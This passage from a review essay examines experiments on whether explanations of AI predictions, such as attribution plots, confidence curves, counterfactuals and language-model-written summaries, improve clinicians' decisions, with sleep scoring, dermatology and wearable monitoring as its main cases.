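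The scorers had two kinds of help from a neural network. Opaque help marked the stretches where an arousal probably began. Transparent help marked the same kind of stretches and added explanations:

- A local explanation put dots on the ten most relevant signals in the minute around a suggested arousal, to show which moments had pushed the network towards it. The scorers could choose between three levels of detail.
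- A global explanation was a bar chart that ranked the signals by their total attribution over many arousals.
- A curve gave the network's confidence at every moment, with a line at the threshold above which it suggested an arousal. The display also marked the likeliest starting point and its confidence value.

The attributions came from DeepLIFT, which, like SHAP, explains an output by comparison with a reference. The confidence curve and threshold aren't attributions, so any benefit of transparent help may come from them.

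The researchers also varied when the scorers got help. In two conditions the scorers had it from the start, and in the other two they scored the recording alone and then used the network to check their work. Each condition covered about the first three hours of one patient's night.

Kraft and colleagues measured how well the marks matched those made earlier at the sleep clinic, using the F1 score. They then divided the scorers' F1 by the network's own F1 on the same recording:

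| Help | Network alone | Scorers with help | Scorers as a share of the network | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later check, opaque | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 38 |
| Later check, transparent | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 66 |
| From the start, opaque | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 18 |
| From the start, transparent | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 36 |

The main result is that transparent help was about 30% better than opaque help as a later check (0.90 versus 0.69). With help from the start, the difference was about 8% and could have been due to chance.

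The 30% figure comes from comparing ratios of the scorers' F1 to the network's. The scorers' own F1 was only about 13% higher with transparent help (0.59 against 0.52). The rest of the increase arose because the network did worse on that recording. When the scorers had help from the start, their F1 was lower with transparent help, and only the ratio was higher.

Kraft and colleagues used the ratio because each condition had a different recording, so the raw scores would partly reflect how hard each recording was. Dividing by the network's score corrects for this only if recordings that are hard for the network are equally hard for people. All eight scorers saw the same recording in each condition. Rotating the four recordings between conditions among the scorers would have removed the problem without adding to their work.

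### Whose marks count as correct

The 30% also depends on the researchers treating the clinic's marks as correct. The network had learned from those marks, so scorers who accepted more of its suggestions would tend to match the marks better. Measured against them, the scorers' average F1 was 0.42 when they worked alone and 0.56 after checking with the network, while the network alone reached 0.70.

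Sleep scorers disagree a great deal, however. Agreement between pairs of scorers in this experiment averaged about 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kraft and colleagues therefore built a second standard from the marks on which the unaided scorers and the clinic's own scorer largely agreed, giving more weight to the more reliable scorers.

By this second standard, the network's help did not change the F1 score, which was 0.57 before and after the check. The eight scorers found on average about 64 of the 76 agreed arousals, up from 51, but they also marked about 90 arousals that were not on the list, up from 56. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers generally could not tell the network's good suggestions from its bad ones.

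The network has an advantage when judged against the clinic's marks, because it learned from them. The agreed marks favour the unaided scorers, whose own work went into the list. The second comparison also pooled transparent and opaque help, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped people reject bad suggestions. But scorers generally added more marks after transparent help than after opaque help, which suggests that the explanations made the network's advice more persuasive.

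One scorer had marked far more arousals than anyone else before seeing the network's suggestions, and then accepted most of the suggestions too. Their marks that were not on the agreed list rose from 156 to 236. Afterwards the scorer wrote that the network had marked 95% correctly.

Doctors use the total number of arousals most, and the timing of the help mattered more for the accuracy of that total than its transparency did. Scorers' totals were closer to the clinic's when they scored first and checked with the help later. They came closest when the later check used transparent help, undercounting by 14%, compared with 43% when they had opaque help from the start. But the difference between transparent and opaque help could have been due to chance.

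### Time and preferences in the sleep study

Transparent help took nearly twice as long as opaque help, partly because the researchers required the scorers to engage with the explanations. Kraft and colleagues saw people speed up as they became familiar with the explanations, and some scorers were about as fast with transparent help as with opaque help. Checking later also took about twice as long as having help from the start, and practice is less likely to shorten it because the scorer has to go through the recording again.

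The scorers rated transparent help higher than opaque help on every measure. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave transparent help 9.0 for usefulness and 8.8 for trust, compared with 7.4 and 7.3 for opaque help. Seven of the eight would use the system as it was or with small changes. Six preferred to have help from the start, although using it afterwards as a check gave more accurate totals.

They rated the confidence curve 8.5, the local explanations 8.4 and the global ranking 7.1, so the attributions didn't stand out. A condition with the confidence curve but no attributions would have shown whether they added anything. Many systems can easily display a confidence value, so it would be useful to know whether that is enough.

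The attributions themselves may also have been unreliable. The global ranking put breathing movements and pulse at the top, although scoring guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. The ranking may reflect how the network really works, but the researchers used random noise as the reference for every signal, and they acknowledge that this may have distorted the attributions for some signals. They argued that an unfaithful explanation would let them see whether scorers noticed. Some scorers did remark that the network relied on different data than a person would, and one wanted it to give more weight to brain waves. Yet all eight called the explanations completely understandable, and they rated their plausibility 8.5 out of 10.

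### Physicians who saw only the prediction

A much larger experiment suggests the opposite about whether explanations help. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Each physician saw 12 images and could enter up to three diagnoses per image. The researchers chose the images so that the model would be wrong on about 2.5 of the 12 on average.

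Everyone saw the model's diagnosis and its confidence. A quarter of the conditions showed nothing else, and the others added one explanation: a heatmap of the regions that influenced the model, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a justification written by a language model. The heatmap is closest to an attribution plot. Because the prediction-only group also saw the confidence value, the comparison isolates the effect of the explanations better than the sleep study did.

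Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Help from the model raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. Physicians who saw only the prediction and its confidence gained the most, about 26 points, and those who also read the written justification gained the least, about 18 points.

News coverage presented this as a firm result. Zewe's article for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about the version in *Nature Medicine*, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. They did on average, but the 8-point gap between the best and worst conditions had a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4, so the experiment doesn't establish that the written justifications made the physicians' diagnoses worse. It also gives no sign that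 explanations improved them.

The written justifications may also have helped physicians judge their own accuracy. Among physicians who read them, those who were more confident tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without any help. This matters because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a specialist.

Xu and colleagues also found that wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, with or without explanations, and described the physicians as resilient. This is hard to judge from the task, because someone who gets 11.5% of cases right alone would probably get none of two or three cases right, so a wrong prediction could hardly lower their accuracy.

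The physicians also followed the model less than they should have. Even with its help, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, while the model was right almost 80% of the time. People who disregard most advice will also disregard most bad advice. In the same task, 320 medical students relied on the model more than the physicians did, which suggests that experience has some effect on reliance.

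### People who had more to lose

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles. These people were right 69.7% of the time on their own, so a wrong prediction could do damage. The model was right for ten of each person's 12 images:

| Help | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change in accuracy when the model was wrong |
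|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written justification | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Each kind of explanation increased both the gains from correct predictions and the losses from wrong ones. The heatmap had little effect, and the written justification had the most. Compared with the prediction alone, the justification added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Since the model was right five times out of six, the net gain was about 2.9 points. At a model accuracy of about 58%, the gains and losses would cancel out, and below that the justification would do more harm than good.

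The pattern seen in lay people could also appear in clinicians whenever they can't check a prediction for themselves. Physicians can draw on experience when they look at a photograph of a rash, but with unfamiliar sensor features they may be closer to the lay participants in their ability to judge a prediction.

Earlier studies fit this pattern, judging by Kraft and colleagues' summary. In a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, less experienced clinicians benefited most from correct, explained advice on X-rays, while experienced ones did not benefit significantly. Kraft and colleagues also cite work from 2021 and 2022 in which explanations made it harder for people to notice the model's errors.

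Seeing the model's answer first may also affect how clinicians decide. In the skin study, some participants diagnosed each image before seeing the model's answer, and others saw the answer first. The two groups' final diagnoses were equally accurate, but a larger share of those who saw the answer first were right only when the model was. Among physicians, this difference was largest for written justifications, at 19 percentage points. The share partly reflects skill, because it also includes physicians who can't diagnose the harder images alone.

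### From better decisions to healthier patients

None of these experiments measured whether patients were healthier as a result. The replayed operations were already over, the skin images came from existing collections, and nobody treated a patient on the basis of the sleep scores. The patients in Periop ORACLE were in surgery at the time, but the researchers compared the accuracy of the clinicians' forecasts. Periop ORACLE was part of a larger trial, TECTONICS, which did measure deaths, delirium, respiratory failure and kidney injury. But TECTONICS tested the telemedicine unit, so its results can't show whether Shapley values help patients.

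Many papers that present SHAP plots do not test whether the plots improve clinicians' decisions. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, which covers patients with an irregular heartbeat, is unusual in stating that it did not study how clinicians understand or use the SHAP output, or whether the models affect decisions or patient outcomes.

A trial to answer the question for wearables would have to be large. Suppose clinicians monitor people with heart failure through a patch, and 20% of the patients are admitted to hospital within a year when clinicians see only the predicted risk. If adding a plot cut this to 10%, a trial with about 200 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it cut admissions to 18%, the trial would need about 6,000 in each group for the same chance.

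The smaller effect is much more plausible. A plot can prevent an admission only if it changes the clinician's decision, the new decision is better, and the patient responds to the treatment. Each of these conditions fails for some patients, and in the experiments above the explanations often made little difference even to the decision.

Such a trial would also have to assign whole clinics, or at least individual clinicians, to one version of the display. If the same cardiologist saw plots for some patients and bare percentages for others, she might learn from the plots that the model relies heavily on one blood value and apply that to all her patients. The two groups of patients would then receive similar care, and the trial would underestimate the effect of the plots. Assigning whole clinics avoids this but requires even more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar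 outcomes.

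## Plots and explanations redesigned for clinicians

A force plot doesn't show when the important readings happened, whether they were outside the normal range, whether the patient is getting better or worse, or what a clinician could do about the risk. The heart specialists whom Haas and colleagues interviewed found several of these details missing.

Researchers have redesigned explanations to fill each of these gaps. Most of the redesigns use hospital data, mainly from intensive care, where monitors record heart rate and breathing repeatedly, much as wearables do.

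### Showing when each reading mattered

In one comparison, 206 clinicians judged three plots that include time. The plots explained a random forest that predicts whether an intensive care patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour. The model uses hourly values of ten measurements from the previous six hours, including heart rate, breathing rate and the share of oxygen in the air the patient receives, so each measurement gets a separate SHAP value for every hour.

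Two of the designs, a temporal force plot and a temporal bar chart, plot these contributions over time, but readers have to mentally combine them with the patient's measurements. The third, a heatmap, shows the measured values and their contributions in the same grid.

The researchers recruited the clinicians through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. They received 217 responses and kept 206 after quality checks. The survey had seven multiple-choice questions with right answers, and it also asked which plot people preferred:

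| Plot | Correct answers | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal force plot | 92% | 30% |
| Temporal bar chart | 90% | 15% |
| Heatmap | 76% | 55% |

The most popular plot, which also got the highest ratings for ease of use, was the one that people misread most often. The researchers point out that people saw the plots only briefly, and clinicians might well read heatmaps better with practice. But a hospital that chose its display based on staff preference would start with the plot its staff understood least. The survey measured comprehension and opinions, so it can't show whether any of the plots would improve a decision about a patient.

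The researchers included one patient who needed a tube for every two who did not, so the base value in all three plots is probably far above the usual risk, as in the fall example with a balanced reference set.

A heatmap of six hours is small enough to read, but continuous monitoring produces a new prediction, and a new map, at every time step. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) argues that nothing connects these maps, so a reader can't easily follow how a warning sign built up before an organ failed. If ten variables are measured hourly for a week, the last map has 1,680 cells, and all the maps together have about 142,000. A wearable that makes a prediction every 15 seconds would produce far more.

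Sorting a wearer's week by time of day can shorten the display. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *HealthCAT*, did this for a neural network that uses seven days of wrist movement to predict whether an adolescent's weight is in a healthy range. The data came from 206 adolescents in the Pacific Islands. The network scores each hour by how strongly that hour supports the prediction. The plot arranges the scores by hour of the day and by the minutes the wearer spent in brisk activity, in light activity or sitting.

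For one participant whom the model correctly placed in the healthy group, 40 to 50 minutes of brisk activity in the hour from 9:00 counted strongly towards the prediction. For another, whom it correctly placed in the group that needs to improve, periods of sitting at 7:00, 11:00, 13:00, 16:00 and 18:00 counted strongly. These explanations are much closer to how a clinician would talk to a patient about their week than a bar for "mean acceleration" is.

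The network scores each hour as a whole, and the three panels group the same scores differently. An hour with 45 minutes of brisk activity and 15 minutes of sitting contributes the same score to both the activity and sitting panels. A high score in the sitting panel therefore doesn't show that sitting affected the prediction.

Yu and colleagues tested the scores by blanking out hours. Keeping only the highest-scoring quarter of hours gave an F1 score of 0.758, compared with 0.635 for a random quarter, so the scores pick out informative hours. Yet blanking out just the lowest-scoring quarter cut the F1 score from about 0.82 to 0.73, a large drop for hours that should matter least. The blanks themselves may have disturbed the network. The researchers did not ask clinicians or wearers to read the plots.

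### Normal ranges and unusual readings

An arrow for "mean oxygen saturation" doesn't show whether the patient's oxygen was low all day or dropped sharply once. *VBridge* (2021), a display for hospital records, lets clinicians open the recording behind a feature as a line chart. The chart marks readings outside the normal range with red dots and line segments, and highlights the periods that influenced the feature. When several features come from the same signal, such as the mean and the trend of the pulse, the highlighted periods can overlap. *VBridge* suggests that these overlaps often mark highly influential periods.

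That is reasonable, but the overlaps also depend on how many features the developer computed. If the developer computed ten features from pulse and one from oxygen, the pulse chart will show far more overlap than the oxygen chart, whichever signal the model relies on more.

The red dots also don't mean the same as the red arrows in a force plot, because the dots compare a reading with a clinical normal range, not with the reference patients. Clinicians would have to remember the difference. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) reports that the designers evaluated VBridge in interviews with four expert clinicians, too few to show how often people confuse the two meanings.

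*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) presents a mock-up of a system that recommends ventilator settings. Next to the recommendation, the mock-up shows how certain the system is and whether any input is highly unusual. The importance of each feature appears only on a second screen, with the available inputs and a simplified set of rules.

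Four physicians found the second screen useful, while four intensive care nurses found it too detailed. These are opinions about a mock-up with invented data. Still, the order seems right for wearables, because a clinician needs to know first if a strap is loose. Even an accurate attribution is of little use when the reading is meaningless.

### Explaining the change since the last reading

Suppose two patients both have a 40% risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. At the last reading, one patient's risk was 70% and the other's was 10%. If the base value is 20%, the arrows in both force plots add up to +20 percentage points, even though one patient is recovering and the other is deteriorating.

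In *DeltaSHAP*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) use this pair of patients to argue that explanations should cover the change in risk. DeltaSHAP compares the model's output with and without the newest readings, and uses Shapley's rule to divide the difference among those readings. For the type of neural network Kim and colleagues tested, an "unknown" reading takes its previous value.

Suppose the deteriorating patient's heart rate and breathing rate have both risen since the last reading:

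| New readings given to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Heart rate only | 18% |
| Breathing rate only | 26% |
| Both | 40% |

Heart rate adds 8 points if the software reveals it first and 14 if second, for an average of 11. Breathing rate adds 16 or 22, for an average of 19. The plot would show two red arrows that add up to 30 points, the whole rise in risk. For the recovering patient, the arrows would add up to −30. Some earlier methods for explaining changes gave only the size of each feature's effect, so a clinician could not tell whether a new heart rate had raised or lowered the risk.

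A plot that explains only the change since the last reading can hide a slow decline. If the risk climbs by one point at each of thirty readings, it goes from 10% to 40%, but no plot shows more than one point of change. The problem is worse when a wearable takes readings seconds apart, because most of the change from one reading to the next is noise. Comparing today with the same time yesterday would probably suit a heart failure patch better, though a developer would have to adapt the method.

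The arrows may also not match the change on the clinician's screen. The model uses a fixed-length window of recent data that moves forward with each new reading. When an old reading drops out of the window, the prediction can change, but DeltaSHAP doesn't assign this part of the change to any feature.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on hospital records, using models that predict deterioration and sepsis. In removal tests, it was up to 62% better than other methods at identifying the features that drove the change, and took 33% less time. The tests measured faithfulness and speed, but not whether clinicians would understand the plots or act on them sooner.

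### Altered signals as advice

Counterfactual explanations come closest to recommending an action, because they describe inputs that would have led to a different prediction. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) reviews methods for generating them for signals. In one of its examples, a model labels a heart-rate recording "at risk", and the explanation shows that a slightly lower spike would have changed the label to normal.

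Software usually finds such a signal by searching for the one closest to the original that changes the prediction. Many methods also try to alter as few time points as possible. A small change to one number in a table of laboratory values can be realistic, but changing a few points in a signal can make it unrealistic because each point depends on its neighbours.

Suppose a patient's heart rate is about 110 for ten minutes and the model predicts a high risk. The smallest change to the signal that lowers the predicted risk might be a single reading of 40, because the network's training data contained no such drop and it responds erratically. No heart slows by 70 beats a minute for one second and then recovers. A clinician who saw the altered signal might conclude that the patient needs a slower pulse, although the change only reveals a weakness in the network. Schlegel and Seidl give the similar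 example of an electrocardiogram with an abrupt peak.

Some methods avoid this by copying from real recordings. One finds the most similar recording that received a different prediction and copies a stretch of it into the patient's signal. Another, CoMTE, replaces entire signals, such as the whole heart-rate curve, with another person's. Each copied curve is realistic, but one person's heart rate combined with another's blood pressure may not be.

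A realistic signal can still suggest a harmful action. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) uses CoMTE to explain a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. In its example, the model would no longer place the patient in the highest-risk group if they had a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, higher blood pressure and less oxygen in the air supplied. The model links supplied oxygen with risk because sicker patients are given more of it, but turning it down could seriously harm the patient.

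Schlegel and Seidl note that counterfactuals meant as advice have to be feasible for the person as well as plausible. For wearables, this rules out many of the simplest ones, such as "lower your heart rate by ten beats", which a patient cannot do at will.

### Turning attributions into sentences

Many clinicians prefer text to charts. For a model that analyses clinical text, *CHiRPE* (2026) reports that clinical experts found SHAP plots of symptoms easiest to interpret when a written summary came with them. Six of the experts' 20 comments favoured combining a graph with text.

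To produce such text, a developer gives a language model the prediction, the largest attributions and the patient's measurements, and asks for a short note. For the deteriorating patient, the note might say that the predicted risk rose from 10% to 40%, mainly because breathing and heart rate increased. The language model could add that this pattern suggests fluid in the lungs. That may be a reasonable clinical inference, but the prediction model had no information about fluid, so the inference doesn't explain why the predicted risk rose. The two statements look alike in the note, so a clinician might take the inference for a finding of the prediction model, and therefore as independent support for a diagnosis that the language model guessed.

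*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the wording of an explanation can contribute. To explain predictions from 48-hour intensive care records with broader clinical concepts instead of single readings, the researchers trained a second network on the prediction model's internal signals. Each concept consists of a group of measurements and the periods in which their pattern is present. A language model then named each concept based on patients in whom it was strong. Some of the concepts linked to a high risk of death corresponded to respiratory failure and to shock that requires drugs to maintain blood pressure.

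For each patient, a language model wrote two explanations, one based on the readings with the largest Integrated Gradients attributions and the other on the most relevant concepts and their names. Both drew on the same table of patient data. Four hospital clinicians compared the pairs for 50 patients. By majority vote, they favoured the concept-based explanations for clinical reasoning and for usefulness in deciding what to do, but the two versions were almost tied on faithfulness.

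Much of the advantage of concept-based explanations came from the concepts' names. When Yeo and colleagues removed the names, these explanations no longer clearly beat attribution-based ones. Names are useful to a clinician, so the gain still has value, but it may reflect the names more than what the prediction model does.

The near-tie on faithfulness is also hard to interpret, because the clinicians could check whether a text agreed with the patient's data but couldn't see what the prediction model had used. Removal tests do measure that, and in them the concepts beat every other method on four of five networks. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source. Researchers could check for this by giving the language model shuffled attributions and seeing whether clinicians found the text less convincing.

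### Letting clinicians object

*Motion2Meaning* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets clinicians challenge a prediction, whereas the designs so far only inform them. Its data come from force sensors under the feet of 93 people with Parkinson's disease and 73 healthy people. A neural network reads ten-second windows of walking and classifies the person as healthy or in one of three stages of the disease. It reached an F1 score of 0.89, but the paper doesn't report keeping each person's windows together when splitting the data, so the score may be too high for new patients.

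A clinician who disagrees with a prediction chooses one of three objections: the input data are wrong, the prediction conflicts with medical knowledge, or the explanation points to the wrong part of the signal. A language model then reviews the evidence and writes a justification. The clinician can accept the result or override it, and the system logs every step.

The system also flags doubtful predictions. It explains each prediction with two attribution methods and measures how much of the recording they disagree on. In a test on 30 cases, they disagreed on roughly 7.5% of the recording when the prediction was wrong and 1.5% when it was right. This is encouraging, since the face-video study found almost no link between the quality of an explanation and the accuracy of a reading. But only six of the 30 predictions were wrong, and the researchers did not compare the flag with the network's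 confidence. In the two cases they show in detail, confidence was 0.82 for the correct prediction and 0.46 for the wrong one, so a confidence threshold might have worked as well.

The researchers then had two language models review the same 30 predictions:

| | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions corrected (of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Correct predictions spoiled (of 24) | 1 | 0 |
| Correct after review (of 30) | 25 | 25 |

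The network alone was right in 24 cases, so each review raised that total by one. Both language models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

The test also left out the clinician's objection, which is the main idea of the system. The prompt in the paper gives the language model the prediction, some measures of walking and the disagreement between the two attribution methods. No clinician took part. The "human-centered" evaluation consisted of readability formulas, the corrections in the table, and a check of whether the numbers in the generated text matched those in the input.

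About a quarter of those numbers did not match the input. Some mismatches may be harmless, such as a correct normal range that the input didn't include. Others may be invented measurements, and a busy clinician would have to check each one to find out.

### Preferences and decisions

None of these redesigns has been shown to improve decisions about patients. Clinicians who saw the time-aware plots answered comprehension questions and stated a preference. Those who saw the ventilator mock-up or the generated explanations gave ratings or opinions. The tests of DeltaSHAP, the time-of-day plots and Motion2Meaning were computational.

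Reviews of intensive care research also found little evidence on how explanations affect clinicians' decisions. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care* reviewed models that combine several kinds of data and found no studies of whether explanations improve decisions. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* counted 64 studies that included explanations. Few of them showed how an explanation would change what a clinician does, and most explained the model's overall behaviour rather than its prediction for an individual patient.

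Brown and colleagues came closest to measuring an effect on clinical thinking. They asked 39 nurses and physicians to rank the five features that best indicated danger in five patients whom the model had flagged as high-risk. The participants then saw an attribution chart, a counterfactual and an if-then rule, in random order, and could change their ranking after each one. They also rated their trust and understanding.

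Attribution charts had the strongest effect on every measure, including the rankings. Nearly half the participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, and they generally preferred short versions. These results support keeping attributions in a redesigned display. But part of the effect on rankings may come from the format of the task. An attribution chart already scores the features, so it is easy to copy into a top-five list, while a counterfactual shows altered curves without indicating which matters most.

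The five cases were synthetic, and the researchers had made sure that all of them looked high-risk to an expert. Adopting the model's view therefore never led a participant to a wrong conclusion about the patient's risk. A study would need to include false alarms to test whether the chart that changed participants' minds most would also mislead them most.
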